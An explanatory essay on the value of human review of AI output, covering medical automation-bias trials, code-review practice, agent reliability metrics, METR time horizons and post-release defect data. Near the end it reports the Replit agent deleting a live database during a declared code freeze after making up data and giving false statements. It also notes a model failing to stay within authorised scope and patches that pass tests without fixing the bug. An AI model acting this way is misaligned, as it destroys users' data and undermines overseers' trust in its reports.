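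The physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Three of the flawed group's six recommendations were sound, so if the group did as well as the other on those cases, it lost about 28 points on the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably includes physicians who never saw the errors. The trial doesn't give a detection rate, because a physician can reject a bad suggestion and still get the diagnosis wrong. But getting three wrong recommendations out of six should have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

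People do much better when finding errors is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues put errors (omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right) into a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%. These weren't errors that a language model had made by itself, and some of them, such as spelling mistakes, are easier to see than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

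In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 drafts written by a model and found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each wrote a final note from that draft. Five removed the false treatment, and the least experienced physician left it in. One error is far too few to establish a detection rate.

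The other study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had trainee doctors edit summaries of patients' hospital stays, some written by physicians and some by an LLM. The trainees made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's summaries. Senior physicians then judged the two edited sets equal in overall quality, but found slightly more fabrication in the LLM's, by about one point on a ten-point scale, though most of it was minor. The trainees may have trusted the LLM's drafts too much, or those drafts may have contained more fabrication to begin with.

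Other studies found much less automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing an image model's prediction in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. That percentage is low partly because the model was wrong only 120 times. The researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten wrong predictions. The pathologists still did far better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

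*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined consultations with real patients. The researchers couldn't reliably tell from a physician's notes whether the physician had help from an LLM. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying the LLM's output, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

All of these experiments involved medical staff. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and a programmer can run the code, so they might catch more errors than a doctor working from a written case. They might also check less carefully if they expect opposing counsel or a test to find the mistakes.

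### When review makes correct output wrong

The break-even rule assumes that a reviewer either catches an error or does nothing, but a reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to measure this. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system running on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

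However, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same decisions.

| CORA's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

If we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34%). They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, usually because they kept their own first answer. Review therefore left 128 errors, compared with 92 if CORA's answers had been used unreviewed.

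The break-even rule therefore needs another term. Let f be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output, and suppose that this costs as much as an uncaught error. Review then pays when

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × L > c.

Here p is 12.5%, d is 34% and f is 10.4%, so the left side is about −0.05L, and review would lose money even if it were free. With a model this accurate, a reviewer with the same detection rate would have to spoil fewer than 5% of the correct answers for review to help.

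This doesn't show that dermatologists should defer to Llama. The questions came from public tests that the model may have seen in training, and answering multiple-choice questions doesn't involve examining a patient. The physicians also had to supply the right answer themselves. If they had only needed to flag doubtful answers for someone else to investigate, they might have caught more than a third of the errors.

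In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together led to losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. A person can improve on a model's decision only by recognising when it is wrong, whereas in creative work they can keep a good paragraph and rewrite a weak one. People with AI usually did better than people without it, so the result counts against human review mainly where the model alone outperforms the person. Much of the AI in those experiments was also older than today's language models.

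Later trials with language models mostly fit this pattern for decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than physicians without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used AI as either a first or a second opinion diagnosed better than those who used conventional resources, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. These results are averages over all errors, so they don't rule out that physicians prevent the few fatal ones. A reviewer who prevents one fatal error may be worth having even if they spoil several harmless answers.

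### How people review code in practice

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood what the code was for without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Software can already do those checks, so the reviewers in that 11% catch almost no additional errors.

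Only 26% of the respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written code, and reviewers don't follow every line of that either. The changes are also getting bigger, according to 67%, and just 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach customers. Without that data, organisations would find it hard to know what share of errors their reviewers catch.

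The testing company TestMu AI reported a more dramatic figure in a November press release, *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). The release gives no sample size, and the 81% includes teams that have done this only once as well as teams that do it every week. The company also reported that 29% of teams that use one model to score another regularly merge output they don't understand, compared with 15% of other teams, so the overall share that does so regularly must be between 15% and 29%. TestMu AI sells tools for checking software, so it benefits from the larger number.

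Developers who distrust AI code don't always check it. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to their project. ITPro reports that 38% of the developers surveyed found AI code harder to review than a colleague's. An earlier report by LeadDev found that 57% of organisations require manual review of all AI-generated code, but such a rule may not help much, because a reviewer can comply without understanding the code they approve.

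Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* is a first-person account of how this happens. An employee at Sentry, which makes software that reports errors in other programs, asked the company's internal agent, Junior, to delete an experimental task board. Junior opened a pull request with a clear description. The employee glanced at the code and thought the agent had probably missed a few references to the board, but approved the change, trusting the automated tests to find any bugs. The job took five minutes of the employee's time and cost $1.32.

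This was a reasonable use of five minutes, because a leftover reference to a deleted experiment does little harm. But the approval also satisfied Sentry's review requirement for that service. Anyone who later counts approvals will find it hard to tell this one from one given after an hour of careful reading.

The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reports hearing of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. The evidence is anecdotal, but this habit would defeat the purpose of having two reviewers, because the person would miss every error that the AI missed.

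### How to make review catch more

Supporters of human review can reply that these failures come from badly organised review. The radiologists in Gertz's experiment caught 80% to 89% of the errors when their task was to find them, so a low detection rate isn't inevitable.

A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener notices. Suppose a publisher plants 50 errors in a large batch of articles and its reviewers catch 35. Their detection rate is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If they also found 14 real errors, the batch probably contained about 20 real errors, so they missed about six.

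Planted errors also give reviewers more to find, which may help counter their tendency to miss errors that are rare. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch will be too high, so it is better to reuse mistakes the model has actually made. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before release.

Smaller batches should help too. The Cisco study recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines of code at a time, because reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. Giving reviewers more time may reduce the severity of their mistakes more than the number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with help from an image model. They gave up a correct judgment for the model's wrong one in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure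 barely changed that rate but seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

Another way to reduce the reviewers' load is to generate fewer drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health workers in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received one, and the staff used only 19.4% of the drafts. If the system had skipped messages that needed no answer, the staff would have had more time to check the other drafts.

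Links to sources make checking faster, which helps because people defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. When Chanda and colleagues' physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But links can also mislead. Physicians who were right when CORA was wrong kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

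These are small numbers, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder in other ways. Still, they are a good reason to ask a reviewer to find the sentence that supports a claim, because a source can look relevant without supporting it.

Reviewers could also answer the question before they see the model's answer, so that they have their own judgment to compare it with. Chanda's physicians did this and still corrected only a third of CORA's errors. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. Answering first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to do the task the model was supposed to do for them. A quicker version is to list what a good report should contain before opening the draft. This would be especially useful for catching omissions, which a reader can't find by checking the sentences that are there.

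The evidence is better for warnings about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

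The improvement might be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong. Suppose a warning light comes on for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of the warnings are justified, but if only 2% are wrong, 14% of the warnings are justified. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong after six out of seven warnings may start to ignore the light.

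## How much results vary when the same task is repeated

Average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to drop human review, because two agents can both be right 95% of the time and need very different amounts of checking. Suppose an insurer receives 100 kinds of claim, all equally common. A predictable agent always fails on the same five kinds, such as claims with handwritten receipts, and always succeeds on the rest. An erratic agent has a 5% chance of failing on any claim, whatever its kind.

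With the predictable agent, the insurer can give the five difficult kinds of claim to employees and leave the other 95 unreviewed. It can't do this with the erratic agent, which may fail on any kind of claim. The erratic agent gets ten claims in a row right only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Its failure rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for a 95% chance of getting all ten right.

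The predictable agent is no better than the erratic one until somebody finds the five kinds of claim it gets wrong. On ten claims picked at random, it would also get all ten right only 60% of the time. But those five kinds are easy to find, because one attempt at each kind shows whether the agent can do it. One success by the erratic agent shows very little. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 successes in a row on one kind of claim to show that its failure rate there is below 5%.

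Repeating a task can catch erratic failures. If the insurer runs the erratic agent three times on each claim and takes the majority decision, at least two of the runs will be wrong on only 0.7% of claims, provided the runs are independent. Repetition wouldn't catch the predictable agent's errors, because it would make the same wrong decision all three times. Voting works only if software can compare the answers and the agent doesn't pay a claim until the vote is complete.

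### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and measure these dimensions separately from the agent's accuracy.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task | Five runs of each task |
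| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after a change that shouldn't matter | Reworded requests, different data formats, and faults in the agent's tools |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | A language model compared the agent's actions with a list of rules |

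Outcome consistency is the part that separates the insurer's two agents. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, four successes give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04.

For example, an agent that attempts four tasks five times each might succeed 5, 5, 4 and 0 times. Its success rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and its outcome consistency is (1 + 1 + 0.36 + 1) / 4 = 0.84. Another agent might succeed 4, 4, 3 and 3 times, which is also 70%, but its consistency is only 0.20. A company could give the first agent the two tasks it always completed, but couldn't safely leave any of the four to the second.

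The researchers corrected this formula after releasing a preprint. According to their dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original version overestimated the variation between runs, so a task scored 0 unless all its runs agreed. Four successes in five counted the same as an even split. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the preprint, gave scores of 30% to 75% under the old formula. Since a task could score only 1 or 0, those percentages are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Even the most consistent agents at the time therefore had mixed results on about a quarter of their tasks. The share of tasks with full agreement may be easier to use than the corrected score for somebody deciding whether to drop review.

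### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and working with files. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, where they served simulated airline customers and could change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

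Accuracy improved substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton reports that the newest models tested were all noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. All three companies have released newer models since.

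How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how we measure improvement. In the tracker's main table, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy more than quadruples, while reliability rises by about a quarter. But a weak agent starts with a high reliability score, partly because failing a task every time counts as consistent. The lowest-ranked agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, almost as much as the highest-ranked agent's 0.83. Reliability still lags if we compare shortfalls instead, but by much less. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the share of failed tasks falls by 70%, and the difference between the reliability score and a perfect score falls by 58%.

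Results for single models are more useful to a company than the overall trend. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. If the model had the same 79.5% chance of success on every task, its expected consistency over five runs would be about 0.48. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, which makes it more like the insurer's predictable agent. However, a score of 0.83 implies that roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and someone who tried each task once could easily have listed some of those as safe.

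Testing with a single wording can mislead too. Most agents coped well when their tools failed, but some did much worse when the researchers rephrased the request. The top agent in the tracker's table kept all of its accuracy when its tools failed but only 84% of it when the wording changed. Customers phrase the same request in many ways, so a company that tests with its own clear instructions may overestimate how well the agent will work for them.

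Upgrading to a larger model may not make results more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order, which can make audits harder because there is no standard sequence of steps to compare each run with. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, newer models are no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right, which limits how useful confidence is for choosing what to check.

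The safety score can make a model look safer than it is. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity of violations, where a serious violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 (1 − 0.064 × 0.6) even though it broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, or about one in 16, with an average severity of 0.6. Across all the models, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare but serious failures.

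The researchers used only two benchmarks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each. They also used a language model to judge violations. Until the researchers' final version, some GAIA agents could find the answers in a file they had been given or on a website, which would have inflated the agents' accuracy.

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models are on track to become accurate enough for none of this to matter. They say unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They admit that extending the current trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Their standard would be far too strict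 for low-stakes work such as the shop's product captions.

### Twenty scripts from one prompt

Outcome consistency records only whether a run succeeds, so a slightly wrong answer counts the same as an absurd one. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott et al., 2026) measured how large the errors were. It reused a 2016 competition in which statisticians each wrote a program to analyse 7,700 datasets they hadn't seen. Every dataset recorded who had received a treatment and how each person fared. The program had to estimate the average effect on the people treated and give a 95% uncertainty range. This was difficult because the treated people differed from the others before treatment. The organisers had simulated the results, so they knew the right answer for every dataset.

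Perrett and colleagues had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, OpenAI's programming model, write 20 separate scripts from the same instructions. They measured each script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome, where a treatment effect of 0.8 counts as large.

| What happened | Number of scripts |
|---|---|
| Didn't run because of coding errors | 3 |
| Typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations | 2 |
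| Typical error between 3 and 2,600 standard deviations | 3 |
| No extreme error, but generally worse than the experts' programs | 4 |
| About as accurate as the middling experts' programs | 8 |

Someone who asked for one script would therefore have had a 40% chance of getting a respectable analysis and a 25% chance of getting one that was wildly wrong. With only 20 scripts, the true chance of a wildly wrong one could be from about 9% to 49%. Even the eight good scripts gave uncertainty ranges that were wider than most of the experts' but contained the right answer less often. The experts used a greater variety of methods than Codex, but their results were much closer together.

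The eight good scripts all used the same human-written package to handle the difficult statistics. The five wildly wrong ones used a weighting method that Codex had coded from scratch. This method gives more weight to untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Each untreated person's weight is p / (1 − p), where p is their estimated chance of being treated. The weight is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.99, but about 100 billion when p is 0.99999999999.

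Codex's third and sixth scripts include a line that caps p at 0.99, and neither made an extreme error. The first and second scripts lack that line and produced the two errors above 100 billion. They also contain other mistakes, including a wrong formula, so the missing line may not fully explain the errors. Still, this difference suggests that the same prompt can easily lead to either a mediocre analysis or a disastrous one.

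Simple checks would have helped. Anyone would notice the three scripts that didn't run, and a rule that rejected any estimate above ten standard deviations should have exposed the four with the largest errors. The rule would have to cover every dataset, because the study's measure squares each error before averaging, so a few enormous errors can dominate it. A person who tried the script on one dataset might have seen nothing odd. Checking only how often the uncertainty range contained the right answer would have missed the problem with Codex's first script, which did well on that test because its ranges were tens of billions of standard deviations wide.

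Another option would be to run all 17 working scripts and use the median estimate for each dataset. Only five scripts made extreme errors, so the median would always fall within the range of the other 12. But the median can't correct a weakness that all the scripts share. None of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly been among the best for this kind of problem.

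The study covers one model, one prompt and one kind of analysis, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Codex also couldn't run its scripts, look at the results and revise them, as coding agents normally do. The experts could polish a single program before entering it, whereas the 20 scripts include every draft Codex wrote.

Perrett and colleagues argue that improving the prompt would take statistical expertise, so any gain would reflect the skill of the person writing it. That is a fair reason for not telling Codex which method to use, but a less convincing one for the lack of testing, because asking a model to try its script on made-up data first takes no statistical knowledge. The results are good evidence against using a first draft unchecked, but they don't show how often an agent that tests its own code would make such errors.

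### Success at 50% and at 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter and more relevant to unreviewed work.

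In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the figures were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. A company that chose Claude Opus 4.5 for its longer 50% horizon could have ended up with the less dependable model, since its 80% horizon was shorter.

Even 80% is low for work that nobody checks. At that success rate, ten independent tasks would all succeed only 11% of the time. If the curve for Opus 4.5 kept its shape at higher success rates, the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about two minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven seconds. These exact lengths are unreliable because they extend the curve well beyond what METR reported, but they show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. A horizon also doesn't show whether a model gets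 the same result when it repeats a task. A 50% success rate on four-hour tasks could mean that the model always completes the same half of them, or that it completes each one half the time.

METR's latest values are unstable because the models have become too good for its tasks. The suite has few very long tasks, so a strong model's 50% horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's original range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR changed its set of tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a fix that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is "at least 16 hours", and METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

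The 80% horizon should be steadier because it depends on shorter tasks, which the suite has more of. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the 80% horizon's doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would take a little over 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. These results come from software tasks that METR can score automatically, and they may not apply to work where success is harder to define.

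An agent that succeeds at a long task may have had human help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If 80 of 100 such tasks succeeded, for example, the agents would have completed fewer than 40 without help.

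A success rate achieved with human help isn't evidence that the help is unnecessary. The agents might have completed some of the others alone, because a person may step in to save time when an agent could have recovered by itself. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

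## How AI-written code performs after it ships

METR's time horizons come from tasks that software can score, so they don't show whether the people who maintain a program would accept the code. In March, METR (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of one problem, then writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if the changed code passes the benchmark's automated tests.

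### What maintainers reject

METR paid four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as they would ordinary pull requests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

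The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% acceptance would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Reviewers rejected patches mainly because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, because it broke something else, or because it didn't fix the problem. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. A patch can pass a test without fixing the problem because a test tries only particular cases. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the test uses the year 2024. A patch that adds a special rule for 2024 passes the test, but the program still crashes on 29 February 2028.

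Taste probably explains some of the rejections, since the maintainers also refused a third of the human patches, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored about half as high as they did on the automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these problems, the length of task it could complete half the time, was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that such estimates are unstable in this case.

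The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may make fewer of them. There were also only four maintainers, and their standards differed. The adjusted gap between test pass rates and maintainer approval rates was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Cognition, which sells coding agents, has since built a benchmark around whether maintainers would merge the code. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each writing tasks for it, along with their own criteria for merging.

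The METR study is strong evidence that one set of tests isn't enough to decide what to merge. It is weaker evidence of how the code affects customers, because a patch's tidiness doesn't determine whether it will run for years without trouble or bring down a payment system. Measuring those effects requires following the code after it is merged.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests opened by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, and each active developer was opening 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many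 as in early 2025. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Human review at the company didn't keep up. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Other studies also found limited or declining human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI in open-source projects had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review tended to decline across 224 organisations as signs of AI automation increased.

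Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterward. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes came more from developers being busy than from faults in the AI-written changes. If removing human review from about a fifth of the changes had caused a sudden collapse in quality, these measures should have shown it.

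A less reassuring result is that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. The researchers couldn't tell, because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

Like Anthropic's figures, revert counts leave out faults that engineers fix with a later change. A permission error found a year later will probably be fixed that way, because other code will by then depend on the faulty change. Revert counts also leave out code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. acknowledge these gaps and add that safer changes may be more likely to get the AI label. They give no separate revert rate for changes that nobody reviewed, so the flat overall rate can't show how those changes turned out.

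### Worse figures from vendors

Companies that sell tools for managing software report more problems. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveys managers about what they have seen. The Finnish trade magazine ETN reports figures from LinearB, which measures developers' productivity. In the table, an incident is an outage or other failure in a live system.

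| Vendor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faros | Records of 22,000 developers in over 4,000 teams, covering two years | Monthly incidents up 57.9%, incidents per pull request up 242.7%, bugs per pull request up 28.7% |
| New Relic | Survey of 200 American technology managers and executives | 78% reported more incidents over the past year |
| LinearB, in ETN | 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers in 253 organisations | Agents' changes waited over five times as long for review as other changes |

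The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request that Faros emphasises doesn't fit the company's other results. If monthly incidents rose 57.9% in the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54%, yet Faros says that each developer merged 16.2% more. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or a few teams may dominate the averages, since a team that goes from one incident to five counts as a 400% rise. Dividing the growth in monthly incidents by the growth in merged pull requests gives a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request, assuming that the teams stayed the same size. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* cites a rise of about 23% reported by Cortex, another vendor, which is much closer to 36% than to 242.7%.

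Larger changes could explain much of this. Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3%, and it hasn't yet adjusted its results for size. Using a rough adjustment, we estimate that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. This weakens the claim that AI writes worse code line for line, although customers still experienced more incidents. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents that started work without a human initiating it, so the report is weak evidence about fully automated development.

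New Relic's survey doesn't separate the effect of code quality from the effect of code volume. A company that ships twice as much code of the same quality should expect about twice as many incidents, so every manager who reported an increase could be right even if quality hasn't changed. The managers were also giving their opinion of AI's effect, and 94% of the same group rated AI code above human code at review. New Relic sells the kind of monitoring software it recommends as the solution.

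The most widely repeated figure in New Relic's report, that AI-generated code introduces roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues, comes from another vendor. New Relic links it to CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, which counted problems found in 470 open-source pull requests, not failures in running systems. Help Net Security attributed a similar figure to New Relic's own study. CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 written partly by AI and 6.45 in the 150 that seemed to be entirely human-written, though it acknowledges that authorship was hard to confirm.

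Length matters here too, because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes affected about 56% more lines than others. If the same was true of CodeRabbit's sample, the 68% difference per pull request would be only about 8% per line. The kinds of fault may be more informative than the total. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI changes. Tests easily miss these gaps because error-handling code runs only when something goes wrong, such as a failed payment.

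The LinearB figures that ETN reports cover delay and acceptance, but not defects. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's, while weaker organisations merged 37% of agents'. ETN says one reason is that an agent's change may have no owner to see it through review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average. Both findings could be right if simple changes merge at once and difficult ones wait. The study suggests that people may use OpenAI's Codex more for simple, well-defined tasks.

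### Security faults

Security faults are especially hard to measure after release, because a program can work for every honest user and still let an attacker in. In BaxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, Mark Vero and colleagues had models write server programs for 392 tasks, ran ordinary tests on them, and then attacked the programs that passed. On average, they could exploit about half of each model's working programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, is long out of date, so the rate may well be lower now, but the result shows that passing ordinary tests can be weak evidence of security.

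TechIntelPro reports that the AI-written changes in CodeRabbit's sample also contained 1.5 to 2 times as many vulnerabilities as the human-written ones, including mishandled passwords and insecure object references. An insecure object reference might let a customer open someone else's invoice by changing a number in the web address. Tests that only open a customer's own invoices would miss this flaw. These ratios are again per pull request, so longer changes could account for much of the difference. In New Relic's survey, 28% of managers said that AI-generated code had introduced new vulnerabilities in the past six months, but they were not asked the same question about human code.

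Software can also find some of these faults. Vero and colleagues automated their attacks, and a team could run similar ones before every merge. These would catch familiar weaknesses but miss mistakes about who should have access, because someone has to decide that before software can test for it.

### Replit and the code freeze

In two well-known failures, the agents could act directly on live systems, so no faulty pull request was involved. Replit's service lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, he complained of overwritten code, made-up data and false statements, but was still positive about the service at the end of his eighth day.

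Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still run the command.

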